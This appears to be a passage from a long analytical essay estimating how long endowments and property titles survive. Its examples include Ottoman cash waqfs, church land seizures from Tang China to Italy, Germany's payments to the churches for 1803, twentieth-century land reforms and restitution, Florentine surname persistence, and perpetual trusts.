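The Bursa rate reflects almost none of the state takeovers, because Cizakca's records stop in 1823 and cover a period in which waqfs failed mostly one by one. At 1.6% a year, about 9% of the cash waqfs operating in 1823 would have survived to 1967, but the law left none of them in control of its own money. The Bursa rate leaves out this kind of correlated loss, which eventually ended the whole system.

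Other governments also dismantled waqfs. In Algeria, a French ordinance of 1844 protected European buyers of waqf property from the objection that nobody had the right to sell it. Egypt abolished family waqfs in 1952, shortly after army officers seized power. Adıgüzel and Kuran write that colonisers, foreign companies and local reformers all expropriated waqfs on a large scale.

The sacred status of waqf property probably deterred rulers for centuries. It was a much weaker deterrent once a ruler had defeated his domestic rivals, needed revenue and could find a legal reason to take the property. By then the waqfs' success had also made them a far more valuable target.

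### Rigid rules or a greedy state

The economist Timur Kuran traces much of the waqfs' weakness to their own rules. He and Adıgüzel explain that each waqf had a single founder, who could not pool resources with others. Nobody could change its deed after the founder died. Islamic law had no concept of a corporation that could act in its own name and change its plans. Altay and Bulut cite Kuran's related argument that cash waqfs failed to adapt to modern banking, which made it harder for them to pool capital over time.

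The size of the cash waqfs' competitors supports him. In 1908, all the empire's cash waqfs together had capital of about 91 million grus. Around the same time, a state agricultural bank only 20 years old was lending 563 million, so the waqfs' share of lending had shrunk as other lenders grew.

Cizakca agrees with part of this explanation. He blames the decline partly on lending rates that founders had fixed without knowing future conditions, and on each waqf's dependence on one person's savings while banks gathered deposits from the public. But he concludes that state policy was the main cause of the final collapse. His Bursa evidence also shows that the rules left some room for growth, because waqfs could reinvest their profits and give money to one another.

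Kuran and Cizakca partly explain different things. Rigid rules can explain why the cash waqfs' share of the credit market shrank, but not by themselves why the waqfs disappeared as separate organisations, since a small fund can survive indefinitely beside a large bank. That happened because governments took their income and then their capital. Rigidity may have made the takeovers easier, since a waqf that could not adapt was less useful to the public and easier for reformers to attack.

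Scholars also disagree about who lost when the waqfs closed. Adıgüzel and Kuran studied the roughly 17,500 waqfs founded in Istanbul between 1453 and 1923, leaving out another 447 founded by sultans, their families and top officials. The waqfs they studied mainly sheltered the wealth of prosperous families and paid for prayers for the founder's soul. They seldom helped the poor, so in Adıgüzel and Kuran's view the shrinking of waqf assets did not necessarily hurt poor people. The picture is more mixed in the Balkan deeds, where Altay and Bulut found that the share of cash waqfs supporting the founder's family rose from 48% in the sixteenth century to 60% in the eighteenth, then fell to 22% by the early twentieth.

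Cizakca gives a more favourable estimate, that by the eighteenth century about half of the spending of Bursa's cash waqfs directly benefited the poor. That figure depends heavily on tax relief, which made up between 20% and 32% of spending from 1667 to 1786. Each district owed these taxes collectively, so the relief also helped better-off households. Food for the poor was 0.7% of spending in 1667 and reached 20% only in 1823. Cizakca's estimate therefore looks high for most of the eighteenth century, even if Bursa's cash waqfs were more charitable than the typical Istanbul deed.

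Turkey's old cash waqfs ended in 1967, but a law of the same year revived the institution by allowing people to found new waqfs. Modern waqfs can govern themselves and have more complex organisations, which removes some of the rigidity that Kuran criticises. But they are new claims with new founders, so 1967 still counts as a total loss for the old cash waqfs.

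## Church and monastic lands

Christian monasteries and cathedrals could collect gifts of land from new donors for centuries, and church law made it hard for an abbot or bishop to sell that land. Private families lost land when they divided it among heirs, died out, sold it to pay debts, or forfeited it after backing the losing side in a war. Abbeys had no heirs to divide their land among, so land mostly passed from families to them. If donors gave monasteries just 0.1% of a country's remaining private land each year and none of it came back, the monasteries would own 26% after 300 years.

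Lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, or "dead hand". In medieval England, a feudal lord collected a payment when an heir took over an estate, profited from the land while the heir was a child, and took it back if the family died out. An abbey had no heirs and did not die, so the lord lost this income. Edward I's statute of 1279 therefore banned gifts of land to religious houses and let the lord seize any land transferred illegally. The Crown then sold licences exempting donors from the ban, and French kings charged for similar permissions. Some English donors also avoided the ban by giving land to friends who held it for a monastery's benefit, an early form of trust, until Parliament banned this too in 1391. These laws slowed the growth of church estates and earned kings some money, but did not affect land the church already held.

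### Nine seizures

Rulers who wanted the land itself had to confiscate it. The table lists nine of the best-known cases. The land shares are historians' estimates, and some are rough.

| Seizure | Church's share of land | What the state took | Main motive | Compensation | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang China, 845 | No reliable figure | Estates of about 4,600 monasteries | Land, taxpayers and metal for coins; the emperor also favoured Daoism | None | Partly: the next emperor let monasteries reopen |
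| England, 1536–47 | A fifth to a quarter, for monasteries alone | Nearly all monastic and chantry land | Crown finance and the break with Rome | Pensions for many monks and nuns | No |
| Russia, 1764 | About one peasant in seven lived on church land | Nearly all estates with peasants | Revenue | Fixed state stipends | No |
| Russia, 1917 | Under 1% | All of it | Revolution | None | Many buildings since the 1990s, but little farmland |
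| France, 1789 | About 6%; older estimates reach 10% | Nearly all | State debt | Clergy salaries, soon stopped and later resumed | No: the pope accepted the sales in 1801 |
| German states, 1803 | Varied widely; about half of all farms in Bavaria | Church principalities and most monasteries | Repaying princes for land lost to France | Pensions and continuing state payments | No |
| Spain, 1798 to the 1850s | About 15% in Castile | About a sixth of church property by 1808, then most of the rest | War debt | Bonds, then clergy salaries | Only for short periods |
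| Mexico, 1856 | Perhaps a fifth to a quarter of national wealth | Nearly all | Liberal reform, then civil war | The sale price at first, nothing from 1859 | No |
| Italy, 1866–67 | No reliable national figure | Most monastic land and much else | War and a budget deficit | State annuities, less a 30% levy | No |

The church did not get most of its land back in any of these cases. Compensation was usually in pensions, salaries or bonds, which replaced a claim on land with a claim on the treasury that had just taken it. These promises varied greatly in value. France's revolutionaries stopped paying the clergy within a few years, while German states still pay today.

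### England, step by step

In 1535 Henry VIII's commissioners, most of them local gentry, recorded the income of every parish, cathedral and monastery, because Parliament had granted the king a tenth of all church income each year. Historians who added up the entries put the monasteries' net income at roughly £136,000 a year, probably more than the Crown's own ordinary revenue.

The survey made it possible to select houses by income. In 1536, the first suppression act gave the king the monasteries that earned less than £200 a year. In the preamble, Parliament accused the small houses of sin and praised the large ones for keeping their religion well. The king exempted several dozen houses, many of which paid for the exemption, and a new office called the Court of Augmentations took over the land of the others.

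A rebellion broke out in the north that autumn, partly in defence of the monasteries. After crushing it, the king executed several abbots and seized their houses as traitors' property. His agents then pressed the remaining abbots to surrender and offered pensions to those who did. The second act, in 1539, confirmed the king's title to every house that had surrendered or would do so later, which also reassured potential buyers. The last abbey, Waltham, surrendered in March 1540.

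The Crown could have lived on the rents, but wars with Scotland and France soon forced it to sell the land. The usual price was 20 times the annual rent, so a manor that earned £10 a year cost £200. By Henry's death in 1547, the Crown had disposed of about two-thirds of the monastic land. Later that year, Parliament also dissolved more than 2,000 chantries and guild chapels. Chantries were small endowments that paid priests to say masses for their founders' souls.

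The sales made the seizure very hard to undo. When the Catholic queen Mary I restored the pope's authority in England, many of the buyers were Catholics, and some sat in Parliament. The pope's representative let them keep the land, and Parliament confirmed their titles in the same act that ended the break with Rome.

### A rate built on about five events

To estimate a hazard rate, we need to know how long each estate lasted before its first mass seizure. Each start date below is approximate and marks either when large-scale church landholding began or when it recovered from the last general disruption, such as the Viking wars in England.

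| Church estate | Start | First mass seizure | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 581 | 845 | 264 |
| England | 960 | 1536 | 576 |
| Russia | 988 | 1764 | 776 |
| France | 750 | 1789 | 1,039 |
| Catholic German states | 750 | 1803 | 1,053 |
| Spain | 1085 | 1798 | 713 |
| Mexico | 1525 | 1856 | 331 |
| Italy | 775 | 1800 | 1,025 |

The count for Italy ends around 1800 because Napoleon's governments closed monasteries there long before the laws of 1866–67. Eight losses in 5,777 estate-years give a hazard rate of 0.14% a year and a half-life of about 500 years.

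The table includes only estates that eventually suffered a mass seizure, so adding countries that never had one would lower the rate. But starting the count after the last disruption leaves out earlier losses. Chinese rulers suppressed Buddhism in 446 and again in the 570s, Vikings wrecked many English monasteries, and the Frankish ruler Charles Martel gave church land to his soldiers in the eighth century, though historians dispute how much. Counting these four episodes as losses, and including the years before them, raises the rate to about 0.19%.

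The eight seizures also amount to at most five independent events. Those in France, Spain, Italy and the German states between 1789 and 1803 all grew out of the French Revolution and the wars that followed, so they count as one. The others were in Tang China, England, Russia and Mexico, and Mexico's may not be fully independent, because its liberals knew of Spain's example. With five independent events, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.05% to 0.3% a year, or a half-life of about 200 to 1,500 years.

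The losses were also heavily clustered in time. Before 1760, the eight estates suffered two mass seizures in about 5,500 estate-years, a rate of 0.04% a year. From 1760 onwards, they suffered six in 250 estate-years, a rate of 2.4% a year. Choosing the dividing line after the fact exaggerates the contrast, but a French abbot in 1750 who judged the danger from the previous thousand years would still have badly underestimated it.

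The church rate of 0.14% covers only mass seizures and leaves out monasteries that closed through debt, plague or a lack of recruits. It is therefore not directly comparable with the 1% to 1.6% for cash waqfs in Bursa, which mostly failed one at a time. A single endowment faces both kinds of danger, so its total hazard rate is the sum of the rates for each.

### Whether the state paid a price

Rulers would have a strong reason to avoid confiscation if it ruined their economy. Two studies look for its economic effects by comparing places within one country.

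Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, compared parishes that the Dissolution affected with parishes that it didn't. Before 1535, monastic land was relatively free of inefficient feudal tenures, but nobody could sell it. The Dissolution created a market for this land, while feudal tenure persisted elsewhere until the twentieth century. Heldring and colleagues found that the affected parishes later had more gentry, more agricultural innovation, higher yields and a larger share of people working outside farming, and that these parishes eventually became more industrialised.

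The main worry about this comparison is that monasteries weren't located at random. Monks may have chosen, or been given, land that would have prospered under any owner. The difference in tenure is a plausible reason why the Dissolution itself could have mattered, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the land would have prospered anyway.

France's revolutionary government auctioned about 6% of the country's land and more than 170,000 buildings in roughly five years. *The Effects of Land Redistribution* (Finley, Franck and Johnson, 2021) compares districts by how much church land changed hands. Districts where more was sold had higher agricultural productivity in 1841 and 1852, invested more in irrigation and used their land more efficiently. The paper attributes these gains to the auctions making landholding more unequal. The advantage faded over the nineteenth century as other districts,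 without a similar confiscation, gradually overcame the costs of reallocating feudal property rights.

Neither study can show whether the Dissolution harmed the country as a whole. If it had frightened every English landowner into investing less, yields would have fallen in all parishes, and a comparison between parishes would miss the damage. The studies do suggest that the places where the state took the most land were not harmed by it. That fits with the fact that the new owners could trade and improve the land in ways the monks could not.

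Governments did bear some costs. The English Crown gave up a permanent income to pay for a few years of war. France issued paper money, the assignats, against the church land it expected to sell, then printed so much that the notes were almost worthless by 1796. Ordinary holders of money bore much of that cost.

Guive's argument that owners resist expropriation because they may be next did not hold up well in England. Landowners had the most to fear from a king who took land, yet many of them bought monastic land from him. Once they had bought it, they had a strong interest in protecting property rights from then on, including their right to keep it.

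### Whether size attracts seizure

In the comment that began his dispute with Trammell, Gwern also argued that large fortunes are riskier than small ones because they attract predators and tend to become corrupt. His main example was the Catholic Church in England, which he thought lost its land because it had become so rich, even though property in England was otherwise remarkably secure. He added that Buddhist monasteries in China and Japan became political and military powers, which led to wars with rulers such as the warlord Oda Nobunaga.

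Trammell doubted that risk rises with size, and pointed out that pogroms had robbed people who were far from rich. Gwern asked in his reply, *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, how robbing the poor could be comparable to robbing the rich when the poor have almost nothing to take. That is a good point about the amount stolen, but it doesn't affect a hazard rate, in which the loss of a family's only house counts as much as the loss of an abbey.

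A case from English history supports Trammell's view. In 1290, Edward I expelled the country's few thousand Jews and took their houses and the debts owed to them. Their community had lasted little more than two centuries. The monasteries were much richer but kept their land for another 246 years, perhaps because they had powerful friends and the Jews had almost none.

The church cases give Gwern some support. In Mexico and England, where the church held perhaps a fifth or more of the land or wealth, it kept its estates for 331 and 576 years respectively. Spain's church, with about 15% of the land in Castile, kept its estates for 713 years, and France's, with about 6%, for 1,039. Four cases can't establish a pattern, though. Mexico's church was founded too late for its estates to have lasted a thousand years before the liberal reforms of the nineteenth century, and Russia's church held under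 1% of the land when it lost everything in 1917.

In England, an institution's size did not consistently protect or endanger it. The smallest monasteries closed first, the great abbeys within four years, and the tiny chantries after that. Dividing the same wealth among more monasteries would not have helped, because Parliament legislated against whole categories of institution.

A group's total wealth probably mattered most in whether it became a target. War or debt prompted most of the seizures, and a government short of money gains little from seizing the property of a group that owns almost nothing. Several groups in England were rich enough to be worth targeting, but the monasteries were a much easier target than the nobility because the king could accuse them of loyalty to a foreign pope and could run his new church without them.

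### What the confiscators left alone

Most of these rulers spared part of the church. In England, monasteries had received about half of all church income, so the church kept roughly the other half after the Dissolution. Bishops and cathedrals kept many of their estates, though later monarchs forced some bad exchanges on them. Parish clergy kept their local land and many of their tithes, the share of farm produce that parishioners owed them. The Church Commissioners, who manage the Church of England's central endowment, now hold more than £10 billion, some of it descended from medieval bishops' estates. Most Oxford and Cambridge colleges survived as well.

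German princes in 1803 and Italy's parliament in the 1860s also largely spared parish property. Parish priests baptised, taught and buried people, and often kept the local records, so a government that closed the parishes would have had to find others to do this work. A monastery's main work was prayer, which a reforming ruler could more easily call useless.

A count of total losses across all English church endowments would therefore show a much higher survival rate than a count of monasteries alone. The rate would be lower if we counted only endowments that still served their founders' purposes. A landowner who endowed a parish altar in 1400 wanted Catholic masses, and by 1560 the parish had a Protestant service. The property still supported a priest, but most founders would probably have said their gifts had failed.

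### Germany's payments for 1803

German states still pay the longest-lasting compensation in the table. Deutschlandfunk's *Hunderte Millionen Jahr für Jahr* traces it to the Napoleonic wars, when France took territory from Prussia, Bavaria and other German states. The empire compensated their rulers with church land. The churches had used the income from that land to cover many of their expenses, so they demanded compensation too. Today, 14 of the 16 German states, all except Hamburg and Bremen, pay the two large churches a total of about €600 million a year.

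These payments have outlasted several German states and constitutions. The Weimar constitution of 1919 required the states to buy them out with a final settlement, and the Basic Law of 1949 took over that obligation. Lawyers told Deutschlandfunk that the states cannot stop paying without compensation. In practice, the buyout requirement has helped to preserve the payments, because a buyout would cost far more in the short run than another year's payment.

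The price is the main obstacle. In 2020, a bill from three opposition parties proposed paying the churches 18.6 times the annual payment, or about €11 billion. Anne Gidion, who represents the Protestant Church to the federal government, said such a sum would leave the churches about two-thirds worse off. Her estimate implies a fair price of about €33 billion, or 55 times the annual payment.

Much of this gap could come from different assumptions about growth. A fund that must replace a payment forever needs to hold

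P = A / (r − g)

where A is the annual payment, r is the return on investments and g is the rate at which the payment would have grown. With no growth, 18.6 times the payment is enough if investments return 5.4% a year. If they return only 4% and the payments would have grown by 2.2% a year, the fair multiple is about 55. The second calculation is closer to what the churches would give up, since many of the payments rise with public-sector wages.

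By 2026, a negotiated buyout was no closer. The previous federal government failed to get the states to agree, and the current coalition left the issue out of its agreement. Several states told Deutschlandfunk that a buyout was not a priority. In September 2025, three politicians from different parties suggested that states could hand over land and church buildings instead of some of the cash, and the churches say they are willing to talk.

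The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) wants to end the payments without compensation. In June 2026, the governing parties and the Left in Thuringia's parliament voted down an AfD motion to stop them, according to taz's *Staatsgelder für Kirchen* (2026). ntv's *Kirchen stemmen sich gegen AfD-Vorstöße zu Staatsleistungen* (2026) reports that the state's churches were still campaigning against the party's plans in August.

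The payments face a more immediate threat in Saxony-Anhalt, where the AfD's draft election programme promised to abolish them without compensation. The party also wants to restrict the church tax there, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Blauer Schoko-Nikolaus und harte Kürzungen* (2026). That tax is the churches' main source of income and raised about €12.6 billion nationwide in 2024, about 20 times as much as the payments for 1803.

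In early December 2026, Saxony-Anhalt's parliament was preparing to vote on the AfD's candidate for premier, Ulrich Siegmund. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Sachsen-Anhalts Sozialministerin Petra Grimm-Benne soll gegen Siegmund antreten*, his party had 39 of the 42 votes he would need in the first two rounds on 8 December, but a simple majority would be enough in the third. If he won and stopped the state's payments to the churches, they could sue, and judges would have to decide whether a state can cancel a 223-year-old debt that the constitution requires it to buy out.

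## Private land through revolution and land reform

Private landowners also lost land in several of the revolutions that took church land. Their losses are harder to count because private land changes hands in ordinary times too, so a new name in the register may mean either a confiscation or a sale.

Whether private land survived a revolution also depends on what we mean by survival. Suppose a family buys a farm in 1900 and sells it in 1930. The family has left the land, but its title has passed to the buyer. In 1945 a land reform takes the farm from the buyer without payment and gives it to a labourer. The buyer's title has ended, but the courts may protect the labourer's title as well as they protected the buyer's. If the government abolishes private landownership in 1950, the whole system of private title ends. Only the events of 1945 and 1950 count as losses of a claim.

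### How much land the new governments took

France's revolutionary government seized the estates of émigrés, the nobles and others who had fled abroad, and began selling them in 1793. In Russia, the Bolsheviks' Decree on Land of November 1917 ended landlords' ownership without compensation and declared private ownership of land abolished forever. Russia allowed private ownership of land again in 1990.

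The table compares these seizures with later ones. The shares are rounded historians' estimates, and some include church or state land.

| Country and date | Land taken | Payment to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| France, from 1792 | Émigré estates, perhaps 3–4% of the country | None until 1825, then government bonds |
| Russia, 1917–18 | All private land | None |
| Poland, from 1944 | Estates with over 50 hectares of farmland, or 100 hectares in total in the west | Small pensions at most |
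| Hungary, 1945 | About a third of the country | Promised but not paid |
| East Germany, 1945–46 | About a third of farmland, mostly estates over 100 hectares | None |
| China, 1950–53 | Over 40% of farmland | None |
| Japan, 1946–50 | About a third of farmland | A fixed price, mostly in bonds |
| South Korea, from 1950 | Tenanted land and holdings above about 3 hectares | 1.5 years' harvest, in bonds |
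| Taiwan, 1953 | Tenanted land above about 3 hectares per landlord | 2.5 years' harvest, in bonds and shares |

Measured by area, private owners kept about 96% of their land through revolution or land reform in France, roughly two-thirds in Hungary, East Germany and Japan, and none in Russia. The share of owners who kept their titles was often higher, because most reforms took only large estates. East Germany's reform broke up about 7,000 private estates of more than 100 hectares and let most small farmers keep their land.

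But communist governments soon collectivized the small farms too. East Germany had pushed nearly all its farmers into collectives by 1960. China's government merged the plots it had just handed out into collectives, which took in about 430 million people, according to the political scientist Michael Albertus in *On unstable ground*. More than half of China's farmland had escaped redistribution by 1953, but private owners controlled almost none of the country's farmland by 1957, so a count that stopped in 1953 would overstate how much private land survived.

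Even where reforms lasted, the new holders did not always become full owners. *Property Rights Gaps around the World* (Albertus 2020) surveys the rights governments granted in major redistributive reforms from 1900 to 2010. Some governments handed out individual titles, while others formed cooperatives or collectives.

### What the payments were worth

When the French monarchy returned in 1814, it gave émigrés back the land the state had not sold, but it let buyers keep the rest. In 1825 the government compensated the former owners with 3% bonds with a face value of up to 1 billion francs. The bonds traded well below face value, and most of the owners had gone without the income from their land for about 30 years. The settlement also helped the buyers. Former émigré land had sold at a discount because people feared the old families would reclaim it, and the compensation removed much of that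 fear.

Japan's government, under American occupation, bought land from landlords and sold it to their tenants. It fixed the price at the start, and wholesale prices then rose more than tenfold between 1946 and 1949, so even a fair price in 1946 would have lost more than nine-tenths of its value three years later. South Korea's government gave landlords bonds that it was supposed to pay off over five years, but the Korean War brought inflation and late payments, and many landlords sold their bonds at a deep discount.

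Taiwan's landlords did better, receiving 70% of the price in bonds payable in rice or sweet potatoes, which protected them from inflation, and 30% in shares of state companies. The price was 2.5 harvests, or about 6.7 years' rent, since the government had capped rents at 37.5% of the main crop in 1949. Buyers of English monastic land had paid 20 years' rent, but this comparison exaggerates the Taiwanese landlords' loss because much higher interest rates would have lowered the market price of their land. Still, few would have sold voluntarily at that price. Counting only lost titles would put them in the same category as Chinese landlords, who received nothing and in very many cases lost their lives.

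### How often governments seize land

More than a third of the world's countries seized large landowners' holdings in the twentieth century and redistributed them, according to Albertus (2021). If exactly a third did, the survival formula puts a country's rate of first seizure at −ln(2/3)/100, or 0.41% a year.

*Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World* (Bagnall, 2025) gives a more direct count of 123 land reforms in 101 developing countries between 1945 and 2020. Over the 6,170 country-years covered, new reforms began at a rate of 2.0% per country per year (123/6,170). In 37 of the reforms, which Bagnall calls state-oriented, the state took land without compensation, a rate of 0.60% per country per year. The other 86 include compulsory purchases such as those in South Korea and Taiwan.

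If the 37 uncompensated reforms were statistically independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 0.8% a year. But they clustered in the 1960s and 1970s, when newly independent governments often followed similar models, so the real uncertainty is larger. The dataset also leaves out Europe and countries that had reformed land before 1945, such as Mexico.

These rates are for whole countries, and the risk to a particular title can be much lower or almost as high. If each uncompensated reform takes 30% of private land, a randomly chosen hectare has a 0.18% chance of being taken each year, while a large estate faces nearly the full country rate of 0.60%.

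An older dataset gives the same overall rate as Bagnall's, but only by coincidence, because it includes laws that gave tenants more security, merged scattered plots or handed out empty public land. Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu (2019), in *The political economy of land reform enactments*, counted 372 major enactments in 165 countries from 1900 to 2010, or 2.0% per country-year. The dataset's expropriation category leaves out land taken for collectives, as Bhattacharya (2020) explains in *Land and Macroeconomics*, so a rate based on it would miss Soviet and Chinese collectivisation.

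Area is a better measure of what owners lost. Governments in Latin America expropriated roughly 140 million hectares of private land between 1951 and 1990, according to Albertus's *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*. If private farmland totalled about 600 million hectares, they took 23% of it in 40 years, a hazard rate of 0.66% a year. The rate would be 0.82% if the total were 500 million hectares, and 0.56% if it were 700 million.

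| Source | What the rate counts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Albertus, whole world, 1900s | A country's first seizure of large holdings | At least 0.41% |
| Bagnall, 101 countries, 1945–2020 | The start of any land reform | 2.0% |
| Bagnall, same countries | The start of an uncompensated reform | 0.60% |
| Albertus, Latin America, 1951–90 | The loss of a hectare, with or without payment | About 0.66%, if private farmland was 600 million hectares |

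For a large estate in a developing country, a reasonable range for the annual risk of loss is 0.4% to 0.8%, which means a half-life of about 90 to 170 years. Small farms were safer, except under communist governments.

Albertus found that land redistribution in Latin America was greatest under military rule, although landowners have often feared that the poor would vote to take their land. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that transitions to democracy made land reform laws aimed at the poor more likely. These findings are compatible because Albertus measured hectares in one region, while Bhattacharya and colleagues counted laws worldwide. Bagnall found that democracies tended to choose market-oriented reforms and that uncompensated reforms were concentrated in authoritarian states. Democracy may therefore make landowners more likely to have to sell their land but less likely to lose it without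 compensation.

### How war communism hurt the Soviet state

Owners would have some natural protection if seizing property always damaged the state that did it. War communism, the Bolsheviks' economic policy during the civil war of 1918–21, is one of the clearest cases where it did.

The government needed grain for the army and the cities, but its money was losing value so fast that peasants didn't want to sell. Armed detachments began taking grain in 1918, and from 1919 the state claimed whatever a household grew beyond its own needs. A peasant who could grow ten tonnes but needed only six gained nothing from the last four, so it made sense to plant less.

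At first the policy brought the state more grain, with collections rising from about 1.8 million tonnes in 1918–19 to 6 million in 1920–21. But economic historians estimate that the harvest fell from about 80 million tonnes in 1913 to 46 million in 1920 and under 38 million in 1921. By then total farm output was about 60% of its pre-war level, and large-scale industrial output was about a fifth. A famine in 1921–22 killed around 5 million people.

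War, blockade and drought caused much of this collapse, and nobody can separate their effects precisely from those of requisitioning. But the government's response suggests that requisitioning mattered too. In March 1921, facing peasant revolts, it replaced requisitioning with a tax in kind, set more than 40% below the previous requisition target, and let peasants sell what was left. Farm output returned to roughly its pre-war level within about five years.

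Taking the landlords' estates in 1917 probably did much less economic harm than taking the crops, because the peasants who worked the land stayed on it. The state needed the peasants' work, so its retreat in 1921 helped them and returned nothing to the landlords. The retreat protected the peasants only until 1929, when Stalin's government began mass collectivisation. Another famine then killed millions more.

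### Lost titles that came back

After communism collapsed, several governments returned farmland to people who had lost it up to 50 years earlier. Bhattacharya lists Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania among those that gave collectivised land, or plots of similar size, to former owners or their descendants. Albania and Armenia instead distributed it to the people who had worked on the collectives.

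The share an owner recovered depended on the country, the date of the loss and the size of the estate. Bulgaria restored title to nearly all eligible farmland within about ten years. Romania's 1991 law returned at most 10 hectares per family, so a family that had lost 100 hectares recovered a tenth. A law passed in 2000 raised the limit to 50 hectares. Czechoslovakia generally returned only land taken after the communist coup of February 1948, which excluded the Germans it had expelled earlier. Germany let the Soviet-era expropriations of 1945–49 stand and offered the heirs to the great estates limited compensation.

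Hungary issued vouchers that former owners could use to bid for farmland. It compensated the first 200,000 forints of a loss in full, then successive portions above that at 50%, 30% and 10%. A family whose loss the state valued at 1 million forints received 360,000, or 36%.

Good records made restitution easier. In East Germany and Czechoslovakia, many farmers had legally remained the owners of fields that the collectives worked, so their claims survived even though they had been worthless in practice. Russia had ended private ownership 73 years earlier, and its government divided collective farmland among workers and pensioners instead of looking for the landlords' heirs. Some land went unclaimed even where governments offered it back, as Bhattacharya notes of Estonia.

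The survival formula assumes that a lost claim stays lost. Suppose a country has 1,000 land titles in 1945, collectivisation makes 900 of them worthless by 1960, and the state restores 600 in 1992. The survival rate is 10% if measured in 1985 and 70% if measured in 1995. The higher figure leaves out decades of lost income. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a farm that earns no income for 40 years and normal income for ever after is worth 21% as much as one that earns normal income throughout (1/1.04^40). A family that lost its land in 1950 and recovered all of it in 1990 would therefore have failed the partial-loss test by a wide margin.

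### England's unusual continuity

England's system of landownership, the usual example of a secure one, grew out of a near-total confiscation. By 1086, 20 years after the Norman Conquest, English lords held perhaps 5% of the land directly from the king.

No later government redistributed England's private land on that scale. Kings seized the estates of defeated opponents, but many families recovered them. Between 1453 and 1504, Parliament condemned about 400 people for treason, and they forfeited their property, but nearly two-thirds of these judgments were later reversed. In the early 1650s, Parliament ordered the sale of more than 700 royalists' estates. Most of the confiscated land seems to have returned to its former owners by the restoration of the monarchy in 1660 or soon after, although royalists who had sold land to pay fines usually did not get it back.

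England has gone about 940 years without a general redistribution of private land, but this is limited evidence that land titles are safe. When an event has not occurred in n years, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its yearly rate is about 3/n, or 0.32% here. England is also a famous example because its titles lasted. In Ireland, under the same Crown, Catholics' share of the land fell from about 59% in 1641 to 14% in 1703, a loss rate of 2.3% a year, mainly through confiscation.

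England's record does not mean that today's owners can trace their titles to the Middle Ages. Someone selling unregistered land normally has to prove ownership only as far back as a document at least 15 years old. A squatter who occupies unregistered land for 12 years can usually defeat the previous owner's claim. Even this very secure system ends some old claims to make current titles more secure.

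### Rich families in Florence

Some of the strongest evidence of persistence comes from families. Barone and Mocetti's *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (2021) compares the people of Florence in 1427 and 2011. In 1427 the city was short of money after wars with Milan, so it surveyed the occupations and assets of about 10,000 households, which had 1,900 surnames. About 800 of these surnames were still in the tax records of 2011, shared by 52,000 taxpayers.

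Because they could not reconstruct family trees, they estimated the average earnings and wealth of each surname's holders in 1427, then tested whether people with the richer surnames were still better off in 2011. The elasticity of earnings was about 0.04, which means that doubling the ancestors' earnings goes with about 3% higher earnings in 2011. People whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5% more than people whose ancestors were at the 10th. For real wealth, which is mainly property, the difference was 12%.

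These effects are small, but any advantage remaining after some 20 generations is surprising. If children kept half of their parents' relative advantage, only about a millionth would be left. For 4% to remain, each generation would have to pass on about 85%. Barone and Mocetti found that mobility was much lower in the fifteenth century than it is now, and suggest that grandparents and earlier ancestors may also influence descendants directly.

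Two people called Rossi need not be related, and one of them may descend from someone who moved to Florence in 1800, so matching by surname can link unrelated families. When Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare surnames and to typically Florentine ones, the estimates stayed the same or rose slightly, as one would expect if false matches were hiding part of a real connection. They also reassigned the modern surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1% of the trials produced an effect as large as the one they had found.

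Missing families are a more serious problem. More than half of the surnames from 1427 have no match in the 2011 data, because the families died out or moved away, or because privacy rules hid surnames with five or fewer taxpayers. If rich families that lost everything were especially likely to leave, the remaining families would make wealth look more persistent than it was. Matched and unmatched surnames had roughly similar earnings and wealth in 1427, which is reassuring but doesn't show what happened to the missing families afterwards. Barone and Mocetti accept that they cannot fully rule out this bias. They also had to estimate 1427 earnings from occupations, and 2011 wealth from real estate income.

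Even a perfect family tree would not show that any property claim had survived. A family could have sold its farm in 1500, lost the proceeds in a bank failure and recovered through a daughter's marriage or a son's legal career. Barone and Mocetti found that people were more likely to work in certain elite occupations if more of their ancestors had done so, which is one way a family's advantage can outlast its property. A land title can also last for centuries while passing through dozens of unrelated families.

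China is a clearer test because the state took the old elite's land within living memory. Their land titles were worthless by the end of the 1950s, but economists who compared families found that the grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite earn about 16% more than other people.

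## Private trusts and charitable foundations

A family that owns land outright can lose it through one reckless heir. A trust reduces this danger by separating control of the property from its benefits. The trustee invests the capital, while the beneficiary receives the income and often cannot sell the capital. The trustee can sell an asset but must hold the proceeds for the beneficiary, and the trustee's own creditors have no claim on them.

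Gift Planning History's *The 1000-Year History of Charitable Trusts* describes an early kind of trust in which a medieval English landowner going on crusade transferred land to a friend, who supported the crusader's wife and children until he came home. Franciscan friars, who arrived in England in 1224, had vowed to own nothing, so towns held houses and gardens for their use. At least 13 Franciscan communities began under such trusts between 1225 and 1230. The arrangement lasted about three centuries, until Henry VIII's government closed the friaries in 1538.

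The separation is also dangerous because a trustee can be careless or dishonest, and beneficiaries who are not yet born can't watch the trustee. English charities suffered from such trustees so often that Parliament passed a statute in 1601 against their fraud, breaches of trust and negligence.

### How long the law lets a trust last

English judges worried that landowners would use trusts to control their estates for centuries, which would keep land off the market and stop later generations from adapting to new conditions. From the late seventeenth century they developed the rule against perpetuities. In its classic form, the rule allows a gift to a future owner only if that person's right is certain to either become fixed or fail within 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. A founder with a one-year-old granddaughter could tie up property until 21 years after her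 death, which would be about 110 years if she lived to 90.

Charitable trusts can last indefinitely. Judges thought the public gained from permanent schools and hospitals, and these did not concentrate wealth in one family.

At least 30 American states, by most counts, now give families much the same freedom by allowing private trusts to last for several centuries or forever. The exact number depends on whether a limit of 360 or 1,000 years counts as "very long". South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, and other states followed after Congress changed the tax on transfers to grandchildren in 1986. The new tax exempted a fixed sum, which could then stay in a trust, free of transfer tax, for as long as state law allowed, and states competed for the business. England kept a limit but replaced the old formula with a flat 125 years for new trusts.

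South Dakota's oldest perpetual trusts are just over 40 years old, so they provide no evidence about survival over centuries. A legislature that allowed perpetual trusts can restrict them again.

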